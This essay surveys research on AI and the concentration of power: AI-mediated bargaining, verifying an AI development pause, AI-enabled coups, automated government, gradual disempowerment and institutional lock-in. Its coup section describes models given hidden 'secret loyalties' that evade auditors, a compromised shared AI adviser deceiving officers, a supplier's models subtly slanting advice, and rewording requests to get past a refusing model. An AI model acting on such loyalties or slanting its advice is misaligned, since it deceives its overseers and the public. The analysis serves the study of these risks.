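Even a mediator that finds every available deal is limited by what each party could get without a deal. Suppose two parties have 10 units to divide, and if they fail to agree, the stronger gets 6 and the weaker gets 2. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over these fallbacks. If the stronger party receives $x$, this means maximising $(x-6)(8-x)$, which gives $x=7$. The stronger party gets 7 and the weaker gets 3, so each gains one unit and the gap between them stays at 4.

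If the mediator finds two more units to share, the division becomes 8 and 4. If the stronger party instead uses its AI to find a better alternative, raising its fallback to 7, the division of the original 10 becomes 7.5 and 2.5, and the weaker party loses half a unit through no fault of its own. A mediator could use a rule that favors the weaker party more than Nash's does, but as long as the stronger party can get 6 without a deal, no voluntary deal can give the weaker party more than 4 of the original 10.

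People who are absent from the negotiation may do even worse. Suppose two firms together gain 2 units by dumping waste that does 5 units of damage to a village downstream. A mediator instructed to find gains for its clients would recommend the deal, although the three parties together lose 3. The villagers would pay up to 5 to prevent it, but only if they knew about it, and a confidential negotiation makes that less likely. Forethought lists price-fixing, which also harms people outside the deal, among the abuses that confidential tools could make easier.

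### Delegates for everyone

One remedy would be to include everyone in the bargaining. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier imagines a society in which everyone has an AI delegate that negotiates continually with the others over noise, traffic, building and pollution. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining were easy enough.

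Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, uses Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle damage a neighbour's crops. When bargaining is free, the rancher ends up with three animals whether or not the law makes him pay for the damage, and the law only determines who pays whom. But suppose that making a deal costs $200, while cutting the herd from five to three would save $150. If the rancher is liable, he will cut the herd without negotiating. If he isn't, the neighbour can't profitably pay him to do so, and the herd stays at five. An AI delegate that negotiated for a few cents would make the deal worthwhile again. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents, also predicts that they will cut transaction costs dramatically, but it says the results will depend on whether the agents work within one company's platform or across several.

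In Krier's scheme, a delivery truck's agent might find that entering a street where a child has asthma costs extra, and either pay the residents or take another route. Ten thousand people living near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name their price for accepting more emissions. To stop homeowners from holding out for inflated payments from a developer, each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these figures into one offer with a common price. Krier argues that exaggerating can only make the deal fail, but that can't be true for everyone. If the developer needs every house, the most reluctant owner sets the common price and may raise it by asking for more. This is the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem again, with more sellers. His other safeguard, a recurring fee based on whatever value an owner claims, is a better deterrent,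 but it also charges people who really don't want to move.

To address inequality, he suggests that governments could provide basic delegates to people who can't afford them, as they do with public defenders, and that communities could make some decisions by equal votes instead of money. He accepts that a society must still decide who holds which rights at the start, and that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs cash. A better delegate would give that farmer only limited help, because his alternative to selling would still be bad.

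Krier acknowledges that his scheme is less useful against catastrophic risks. Nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly pathogen, so he leaves that danger to the state and suggests that the same technology could help the state coordinate faster. Private contracts also cannot restrain a ruler whom no court can punish. Public records and automated audits would make abuses more visible, but somebody would still have to act on them.

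Readers commenting at the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, raised other problems. One thought that people with better agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforces it, and that AI agents may differ in ability far more than people do. Another pointed out that some friction is useful. Writing a job application used to show that the applicant was interested, but AI now lets anyone send hundreds. Another doubted that companies would spend computing power haggling with every customer, and thought society would need large intermediary institutions between individuals and the state. The point about unequal agents is hard to dismiss, because a slightly better delegate might win most of the time. Krier compares delegates to phones, noting that a billionaire's works no better than anyone else's, but phones don't negotiate against one another.

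### Checking a pause

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, in *War on the Rocks*) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a set amount of computation. Large data centres are easier to watch than biological laboratories because they consume a lot of power and depend on specialised chips. But the same data centre may serve ordinary customers, scientists and spies. To confirm that a run stayed under the limit, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training itself. This information would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

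Better AI doesn't necessarily solve this. Software that can spot a hidden training run can also extract secrets from innocent-looking records, and a later system may extract more from the same records. The inspected country fears this, so it hands over less. That makes it harder to tell whether the country is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Daley recommends designing for "filterability", so that inspections separate the answer about compliance from everything else and the inspected country can check what information left the building. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he says it is conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

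Even perfect inspectors could be too slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development by a leading country and a follower six months behind. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, rather than six, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it restarted after complying for two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more computing power to close the same visible gap.

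Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. When one country catches the other in time, it restarts its own programme and they race. With a probability $p$ of detection in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 3.2\le 2.5$$

which requires $p$ to be at least 32 percent. As the time available shrinks, reaching 32 percent takes more monitoring each month. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed price, that budget runs out when the time available falls to 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9 of the pause.

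| Assumption | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Responding to a breach takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

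A follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Even then, halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied many of the inputs, has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any period in the table.

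Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. At a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself, though in the same simulation a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final milestone first. The monitoring costs include only resources, not the secrets that worry Daley, and including those would end the agreement sooner. The more general result, that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate, depends much less on the numbers chosen.

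The agreement also depends on the leader's threat to restart the race if the follower cheats. Gan's main example assumes fairly mild risks from a race, but in the underlying scenario a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join in. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing becomes survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. On those assumptions, the agreement works for little more than four months.

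### How a leading state might bind itself

A country that expects its lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to accept monitoring, because giving rivals warning would weaken its advantage. But its rivals may then consider attacking before it becomes dominant. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

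A government can't prove its good intentions by spending a great deal of money. One that secretly planned to dominate would spend the same amount, since avoiding an early attack would be worth even more to it. A penalty for breaking a promise not to seek dominance works better, but only if the penalty exceeds what the government would gain. If dominance is worth 100 and the penalty is 40, an aggressive government will break its promise and come out 60 ahead. AI could make the country so rich that a penalty that looks enormous today would seem trivial. A later president may also want different things from the one who made the promise.

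Patell and Guest describe several speculative devices. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that it would forfeit them if it attacked. The host would have to be able to destroy the chips quickly, because the United States might try to recover them by force. "Active shields" would be weapons that fire only in response to aggression, though either side might fool their sensors. Under automatic degradation, a system that detected an American first strike would cut the power to important military data centres, but a false alarm could disarm a country that had not attacked.

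They think a combination of smaller measures might reassure rivals enough to prevent a war, if those rivals aren't sure that dominance is possible or that the United States wants it. These measures could include diplomacy, stronger congressional control over the use of force, and AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty.

The hardware for the stronger versions is not ready. Chips with built-in, verifiable limits on their use (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) may still need "several years" of development, according to a 2025 estimate that Patell and Guest cite. Commercial processors already include trusted execution environments, so a pilot of confidential mediation wouldn't have to wait for these chips. But proving which program ran on one processor is much easier than proving that a country has no secret data centre, and a rival would need both proofs before relying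 on an agreement.

### Promises and threats

A device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose that country A can do 5 units of damage to country B, but would lose 1 unit itself, and demands 3 units from B. B can safely refuse today, because carrying out the threat would leave A worse off. But if A can hand the decision to a machine that will carry out the threat if B refuses, and that A can't switch off, B loses 5 by refusing and only 3 by giving in, so it gives in. B might protect itself by committing never to give in, but it would have to do so before A commits. If they commit at the same moment, the machine does the damage and they lose 6 between them. Both would therefore want to commit early, perhaps before they understand what they are committing to.

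The ability to bind itself can also make a country a target. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States had this ability, adversaries might coerce it into unreasonable commitments as well as reasonable ones. A government without it can respond to such demands by saying that it has no way to bind itself. They suggest concentrating on mechanisms that suit only reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, which would rule out some forms of extortion. Short commitments would also do less damage than ones that machines enforce indefinitely.

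Banning threats altogether would go too far, though, because peaceful agreements also depend on them. In Gan's model, each country refrains from cheating because it believes that the other would restart its own programme in response. A country could build a machine to guarantee that response even if its leader were too frightened of a race to carry out the threat, but the machine would also start the race after a false alarm.

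## Arguments that automated government concentrates power

A machine that restarts an AI race regardless of what its country's leader wants takes away that leader's ability to refuse. Automating a government could do the same to thousands more people. Rulers depend on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, and the restraint this places on rulers is called the human check. AI doing those jobs would refuse only if someone had designed it to.

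### Coups without supporters

The most detailed version of this argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. The systems that existed when the paper came out in April 2025 were far less capable.

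More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any of them were in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter has to win over people who may report him. A plotter who controlled AI soldiers wouldn't need to persuade anyone. He might not need many AI soldiers either, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

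The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Forethought imagines a country under threat that hurries to replace its soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. A commander-in-chief has the right to give most orders, and it is hard to specify in advance when a machine should refuse one. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the law supports them.

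Military competition makes hurried decisions like this more likely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will conclude that faster and cheaper machines should replace human operators. It adds that a country might want even its enemies to keep people in charge of their weapons, because people can disobey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that someone who hacks an automated army can use it, whereas a bomb would only destroy it.

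A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one actor's interests. The head of an AI company could have obedient AI systems build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors, until models with the hidden loyalty were running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought calls this deception basic and easy to discover. Building a secret loyalty into a prominent model would currently take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice, but they would be less likely to notice if AI did the work. Detection methods will improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or may not get to see its training data.

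The paper's other concern is that a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest models. Rising costs, a runaway lead in research or a government decision to merge all the leading projects could put one organisation far ahead. Its security rules might then bar most staff from using its strongest models, while a few executives or officials insisted on using them. Those few would have better legal, political and technical advice than anyone whose job is to restrain them. They could also use this advantage to get loyal systems into the army or to hide secret loyalties from auditors, so each danger makes the others worse.

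The history of coups supports the claim that rulers need people. The claim that AI will remove this need rests on reasoning about incentives and on hypothetical scenarios, and is least certain about the transition. A ruler who replaces his soldiers with robots will at first still need a smaller group of people, such as engineers, chip suppliers and power station workers. AI might eventually do their jobs as well. Until then, they could stop a coup that the army no longer can, although a ruler would find a few hundred engineers easier to bribe or frighten than an army.

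### Officials, leaks and courts

Automation could weaken the rule of law without a coup. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) consider what would happen if AI agents took over much of the work of US federal employees. An official who receives an unlawful order has reasons besides conscience to refuse it. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, and a later administration may prosecute those who obeyed. Neither reason applies to AI agents, which developers will by default optimise for obedience.

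Soldiers and officials can also expose government wrongdoing, as they did with the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. The government will design its AI systems to keep secrets, so officials may be tempted to give the most controversial work to AI instead of people.

Automated government can harm people before a court can intervene. If software unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 100,000 people overnight, a judge who would have blocked the policy would learn of it too late, and the claimants would have to sue for compensation, which is difficult to win from the federal government. If an AI system harms people online without revealing whom it acts for, the victims may not know whom to sue.

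O'Keefe and colleagues expect the president to gain more from AI than Congress or the courts. The executive branch has more tasks to automate and can act as a unit, while Congress has hundreds of members who disagree. The gap between the branches could therefore widen even if they all had the same software.

They argue that existing AI is good enough for many of these problems to arise. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) supports this by comparing AI systems in different political regimes. It finds that features such as merged databases, weak oversight and too much reliance on automation help authoritarian rule in democracies as well as in dictatorships, and that the AI need not be advanced or even accurate. This is better evidence for the legal argument than for the coup argument, because an inaccurate database can help a government escape accountability but can't take the place of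 soldiers in a coup.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter don't oppose AI in government, and some of them want it used extensively. An elected president is entitled to have lawful policies carried out, and officials sometimes obstruct lawful policies as well as unlawful orders. Their article is a research agenda, so it offers hypotheses and questions and doesn't estimate how often officials refuse unlawful orders.

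### What refusals are worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much could depend on such refusals. Suppose that an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officials, that any one of them can stop it, and that each refuses with a probability of 10 percent. If they decide independently, the order gets through with a probability of

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

So 20 people who nearly always obey can still stop most unlawful orders. If AI that always obeys replaces 17 of them, only three people could refuse, and the order gets through with a probability of $0.9^3$, or 73 percent. But if a single AI model that refuses 90 percent of such orders takes the 17 jobs, the probability falls to $0.1\times 0.9^3$, or 7 percent. The model would need to refuse only about 83 percent of such orders to match the 17 people it replaced.

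| Who handles the order | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|
| 20 officials who decide independently | 12% |
| 3 officials, and AI that always obeys | 73% |
| 3 officials, and one AI model that refuses 90% of unlawful orders | 7% |
| The same, but the ruler can try ten wordings on the model | 47% |
| 20 officials who tend to refuse the same orders | 51% |

Real officials don't decide independently, because they read the same legal memo and fear the same minister. Suppose that half of all unlawful orders look lawful enough for everyone to obey, and that each official has a 20 percent chance of refusing each of the rest. The average refusal rate is still 10 percent, but 51 percent of orders now get past all 20 officials. With only three officials left and obedient AI in the other posts, 76 percent get through. On these assumptions, the human check was much weaker before automation, and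 automation removes less of it. Officials can also make one another more likely to refuse, as when one resignation encourages others.

The 7 percent chance that the order gets through depends almost entirely on one model. A ruler would have to persuade or replace each of 17 officials, any of whom might go to a newspaper, but he could remove the model's tendency to refuse with a single update, which would bring the figure back to 73 percent. He could also keep rewording the request. If each new wording had an independent 10 percent chance of working, ten wordings would get past the model 65 percent of the time, and the order would get through 47 percent of the time overall. An official who received the same improper request ten times would probably tell someone. For a law-following AI, meaning one designed to refuse unlawful orders whoever gives them, the refusal rate under repeated requests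 matters more than the rate on a first request.

Officials may also refuse lawful orders by mistake. If each of the 20 officials mistakenly blocked one lawful order in 200, together they would block almost 10 percent. An elected government could reasonably want fewer people in the chain for this reason, though it would also want fewer when its orders were unlawful.

### Losing influence without a plot

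*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process in which nobody tries to seize power. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian rule, and both became democracies after about two generations. States that live on oil revenue can move in the opposite direction, because the government needs little from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

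If AI does most of the work, AI companies will pay most of the taxes, and many more governments could come to resemble oil states. Each step might look sensible. A tax office might automate because software is cheaper, or an army because its rival has. Legislators might ask AI what to put in a bill, and the law could grow so complicated that citizens need AI to understand it. Crime may fall and public services improve. Elections would still take place, but a government that needs little from its voters loses less by ignoring them, and police with good enough surveillance can stop protests before they start.

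Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one part of society corrects the problem in another, the problem can move elsewhere. If people lose their wages to AI, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer depend on them for revenue.

Gradual disempowerment need not favour a small group of people. Ministers who can't follow the systems that advise them may lose influence along with everyone else, and much of the power may effectively pass to AI. This risk therefore overlaps with power concentration but isn't the same, and limiting how many robots a president can command would do little to prevent it.

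The argument is a good explanation of how a society could end up in a situation nobody chose. It is less convincing if governments also serve citizens out of habit, law or conviction. Norway has been rich in oil for decades and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. Voters would also have years to object while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat most such objections, because countries and companies that hold back will fall behind. They suggest measuring the trend, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes, which would provide a test the theory currently lacks.

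### How governance tools could do it

Facilitators, forecasters and charter software don't command troops, but they could still move power to fewer people.

Whoever controls a tool can influence everyone who relies on it. For example, an AI facilitator might interview forty officials and write the summary they all read. A slight slant in that summary could settle the decision without anyone noticing. Forethought describes a more extreme case, in which most officers use the same AI adviser. Coup plotters gain control of it and make it tell every officer at once that the coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed because their opponents believe they have already lost. Using several independent advisers and letting officials read the original interviews would help.

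An honest tool can have a similar effect if only one side has it, for example if a president has charter software and the legislature doesn't. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use legal powers it has never had the staff to use. If every business breaks some minor regulation, a government that can inspect all of them can choose to prosecute only those that fund the opposition. Giving opponents the same software wouldn't stop this, because they don't control the prosecutors.

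Equal access wouldn't prevent private coordination among insiders either. People who want to seize power have to find out who would join them, and each conversation is risky. A confidential mediator would reduce that risk by revealing support only when enough people have declared it. It would also protect officials who want to expose a minister's crimes. The problem is hard to fix because removing the secrecy would remove that protection too.

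A government can also become dependent on an AI supplier. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes a hypothetical company, Apex AI, that provides the advisers and data analysis for a council in charge of all American AI development. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal is dropped. The models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour its interests, but no weaker model can detect this. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants are told that the merger is good for the country. The government bought everything legally and has full access to what it bought. It would have been safer with a second supplier, or with enough economists of its own to check the forecast.

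### Replies to the argument

If powerful AI spreads quickly, nobody will have exclusive access to it. Hadshar gives several reasons why it might. Humans might never lose control of the pace of AI research, or its acceleration might fade soon enough for slower companies to catch up, and competition could lead companies to keep releasing better models to consumers. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of capabilities could preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields where defence has the advantage could even make the world more stable.

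However, companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. If research moved ten times as fast, a six-month delay would be worth five years of progress at today's rate. Even rapid spread would only solve the problem of exclusive access. A citizen with an excellent AI lawyer still doesn't command the police, so a president with an obedient AI workforce would keep most of the advantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that wide access has its own dangers, because it may be harder to monitor. It also says that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Many looser warnings about concentrated power don't explain this, but according to the coup argument, correction would fail because AI replaces the people who would have done it.

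Another reply is that governments adopt technology too slowly for automation to concentrate power this way. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that the federal government will probably lag behind private firms for some time. Slow adoption would preserve the human check inside the state, but it would also leave regulators less able to supervise AI companies. Those companies could meanwhile replace their own employees, who might otherwise have reported a secret loyalty. A company can't arrest anyone or pass a law, so an obedient government workforce seems the more direct threat in the short run, but that changes if the state comes to depend on the company. One response is to choose carefully which parts of government automate first. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the constitutional balance may require speeding up AI adoption in Congress and especially in the courts. A court that could read a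 million documents overnight would have a better chance of stopping an unlawful order in time.

A leader could also use the fear of a coup as a pretext for one. For example, a president could accuse an AI company of hiding secret loyalties in its models and take it over, claiming to protect democracy. If such loyalties are as hard to detect as Forethought fears, the company couldn't prove its innocence. The takeover would then give the president control of the strongest AI, which is the kind of centralisation the paper warns against. A company with something to hide could use the same fear to keep inspectors out, by claiming that the government wants its models for a coup. Forethought advises against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, but a president seeking power would claim that it was. The original danger is still real, but this potential for abuse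 counts against any remedy that lets one office both make the accusation and take control of the models.

### How experts rank the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks that AI could pose in the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

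Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5. The experts gave it an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 11 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent chose power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. Governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI, was outside the top five on both lists. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 14 and 17 percent without new precautions.

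The exact ranks mean little, since the three risks above power centralisation all scored 3.49. The 95 percent interval around the 18 percent figure runs from 12 to 25. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed expertise in, so 80 people rated power centralisation and 155 rated governance failure. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

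The 18 percent also isn't the probability of a coup, because the study defines power centralisation to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and catastrophe to include financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths or "authoritarian lock-in". One expert justified a rating by noting that ten companies, most of them in AI, made up 38 percent of the S&P 500 share index. Another was thinking about large firms squeezing out start-ups.

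The experts expected precautions to reduce the danger from competition between AI developers from 17 percent to 7 percent, but the danger from power centralisation only from 18 percent to 11 percent. One explained that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The comparison is rough, because each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be.

The study can't show that experts fear concentrated power more than they fear institutions that can't keep up, so it can't justify being wary of giving governments more AI on those grounds. Different people rated the two risks, and failing institutions are one way for power to become concentrated. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 percent because that failure leads to other harms, such as reckless races to build autonomous weapons.

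## Arguments that AI could make institutions permanent

So far, people who have seized great power have eventually lost it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own citizens after Stalin died, and the Chinese could return to fairly normal lives after Mao. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing one could say about the main totalitarian regimes was that they didn't last long. Some researchers think AGI could remove the usual reasons regimes end, so an institution founded this century might last for millions of years, whether good or bad.

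### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. For example, if ten possible constitutions each have a 10 percent chance of governing the world in the year 3000, an event that raises one constitution's chance to 95 percent locks it in, even if that constitution takes another century to come into force.

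They worry most about global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any will adopt values from outside it.

These probabilities are meant to be what an observer would predict after watching millions of civilisations like ours, rather than anyone's personal guess, although even this observer couldn't foresee the weather or the genes of future people. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* instead calls something locked in when it is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that definition because it requires deciding who has the option to change things, which is unclear if the world is full of beings designed not to want change. Their own definition also has a drawback, because it doesn't distinguish a ruler who imposes his first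 idea on everyone from a society that has thought for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind.

*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a looser definition, in which some feature of the world, usually a harmful one, stays stable for centuries or longer. It concedes that even a precise definition is extremely hard to apply.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

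Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make a permanent institution feasible, but they mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to build one. They think it is possible that almost nobody would want an institution that its founders couldn't change.

Storing the founders' values is the easiest part of making an institution permanent. The people who wrote the Bible left a text, but nobody can ask them about technologies they never imagined. An AGI could spend years learning what the founders of a constitution meant, including in unusual cases, and people could still consult it a million years later. Copying errors are easy to correct. Suppose a particular digit has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted in each copy of a record between inspections, and each inspection changes every copy to match the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five,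 about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep copies on several continents in case a meteorite destroyed every copy in one building.

Getting AI to act on the stored values is harder. Developers can't yet reliably make AI pursue the goals they intend, which is called the alignment problem. But Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution would only have to solve an easier version, because human-level AI would be enough. If the institution already dominated the world, it could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow, expensive AI and inspect that AI thoroughly. The AI's values would also only have to be close to the founders', since the founders' grandchildren might depart from those values further than the AI would.

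Even a well-aligned AI has to keep learning about the world, which could change its values. To prevent this, an institution could keep an untouched copy of the original AI as a judge. For hard cases, it would start several copies of the judge, give each a different summary of the facts and have them compare their conclusions. It would often reset AI that did routine work to an earlier, tested state. AI doing research that takes months of accumulated knowledge couldn't be reset as often, so copies that had learned less would have to approve each new design. If an argument regularly changed the values of AI exposed to it, the institution could keep that argument from its AI, or stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI systems have interests of their own, treating them this way could be a moral catastrophe.

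An institution also has to survive disasters and enemies. Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation per century. At that rate, an institution would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to do better, because asteroids and volcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight, which kills crops, and AI could run on nuclear power.

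As for human enemies, they assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. AI would do all its essential work, so strikes and desertions couldn't bring it down. If necessary, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing hardware roughly equivalent to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched, but computing gets much cheaper every decade. They doubt that the institution would need this much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from amassing weapons, from leaving for parts of space it doesn't control, and possibly from spreading certain ideas.

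They consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid, but are less certain of the argument about AI's loyalty because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stopping all progress. Alien civilisations are the main exception, because one might be stronger than anything from Earth.

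The argument depends heavily on the assumption of dominance. If a large majority of the world's military and economic powers agreed to create and arm such an institution, they might well overcome the technical obstacles, but getting them to agree would be a political problem.

### A constitution that enforces itself

William MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) how a country, company or alliance that dominated the world after AGI could make a constitution permanent:

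1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police robots might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building robots that don't, and consult the AGI when the text is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the AGI behaves, in several places.
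4. As the AI systems that enforce the constitution learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But to rule on a case about the internet, the ghosts would first need a briefing on what had happened since 1787, and whoever wrote it could influence the ruling. Giving several copies different briefings would help, unless every briefing left out the same fact.

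A country that didn't dominate the world could still do this within its own borders, and two countries could do it with a treaty. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI was aligned with the treaty, which MacAskill thinks would be possible in principle once researchers can read an AGI's goals from its neural weights. Both countries might want such a treaty to avoid a conflict, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI enforcers could solve commitment problems like those that lead a declining country to attack a rising one. But as with a pause in AI development, inspectors could check only the machines they knew about, and a president might have a hidden factory making robots loyal only to him.

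A treaty enforced by AI is reliable but not permanent if the two legislatures can still amend it by voting and the AI accepts the result. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good if an institution could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

### Other ways to fix the future

MacAskill also suggests that rulers might stop dying or copy their minds. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Caplan thought succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But death may matter less than this suggests. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

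Governments could also design citizens, human or artificial, who approve of the regime and so need little surveillance. People might alter their own minds too. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself permanently certain of his faith. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once nearly everything had been invented. Finally, if distant star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely.

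A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. One likely to last ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanence depends on how quickly the risk of failure shrinks. If a regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten of these doubling periods, or more than 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If the chance halves with each period, to 5 percent, then 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

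MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. Suppose that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The expected variance falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that the outcome is completely settled this century, or if the odds are certain to shift this century from 50:50 to about 79:21, in one direction or the other. Because both cases fit the estimate, it does not imply a one-in-three chance of a permanent regime.

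He presents the figure as his own view, based on a series of judgments, and does not derive it. He cites forecasts at the time from the site Metaculus of a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. He also thinks that AGI would more likely than not bring explosive growth, that one country or alliance would then pull far ahead, and that people able to entrench themselves would try. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a Forethought summary of the essay, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

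The last of these judgments has the most historical support. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But history can't show how often such attempts would succeed with AGI. A reader who doubts that one country would pull far ahead could reasonably put the figure much lower than a third.

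### From emergency measure to permanent rule

A permanent institution can develop without anyone intending it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AGI speeds up wars and shifts of power, leaders may need much more stable institutions just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they have set up central enforcement of treaties, making it last centuries longer might take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that surveillance introduced to stop bioweapons could also help those in power stay in power.

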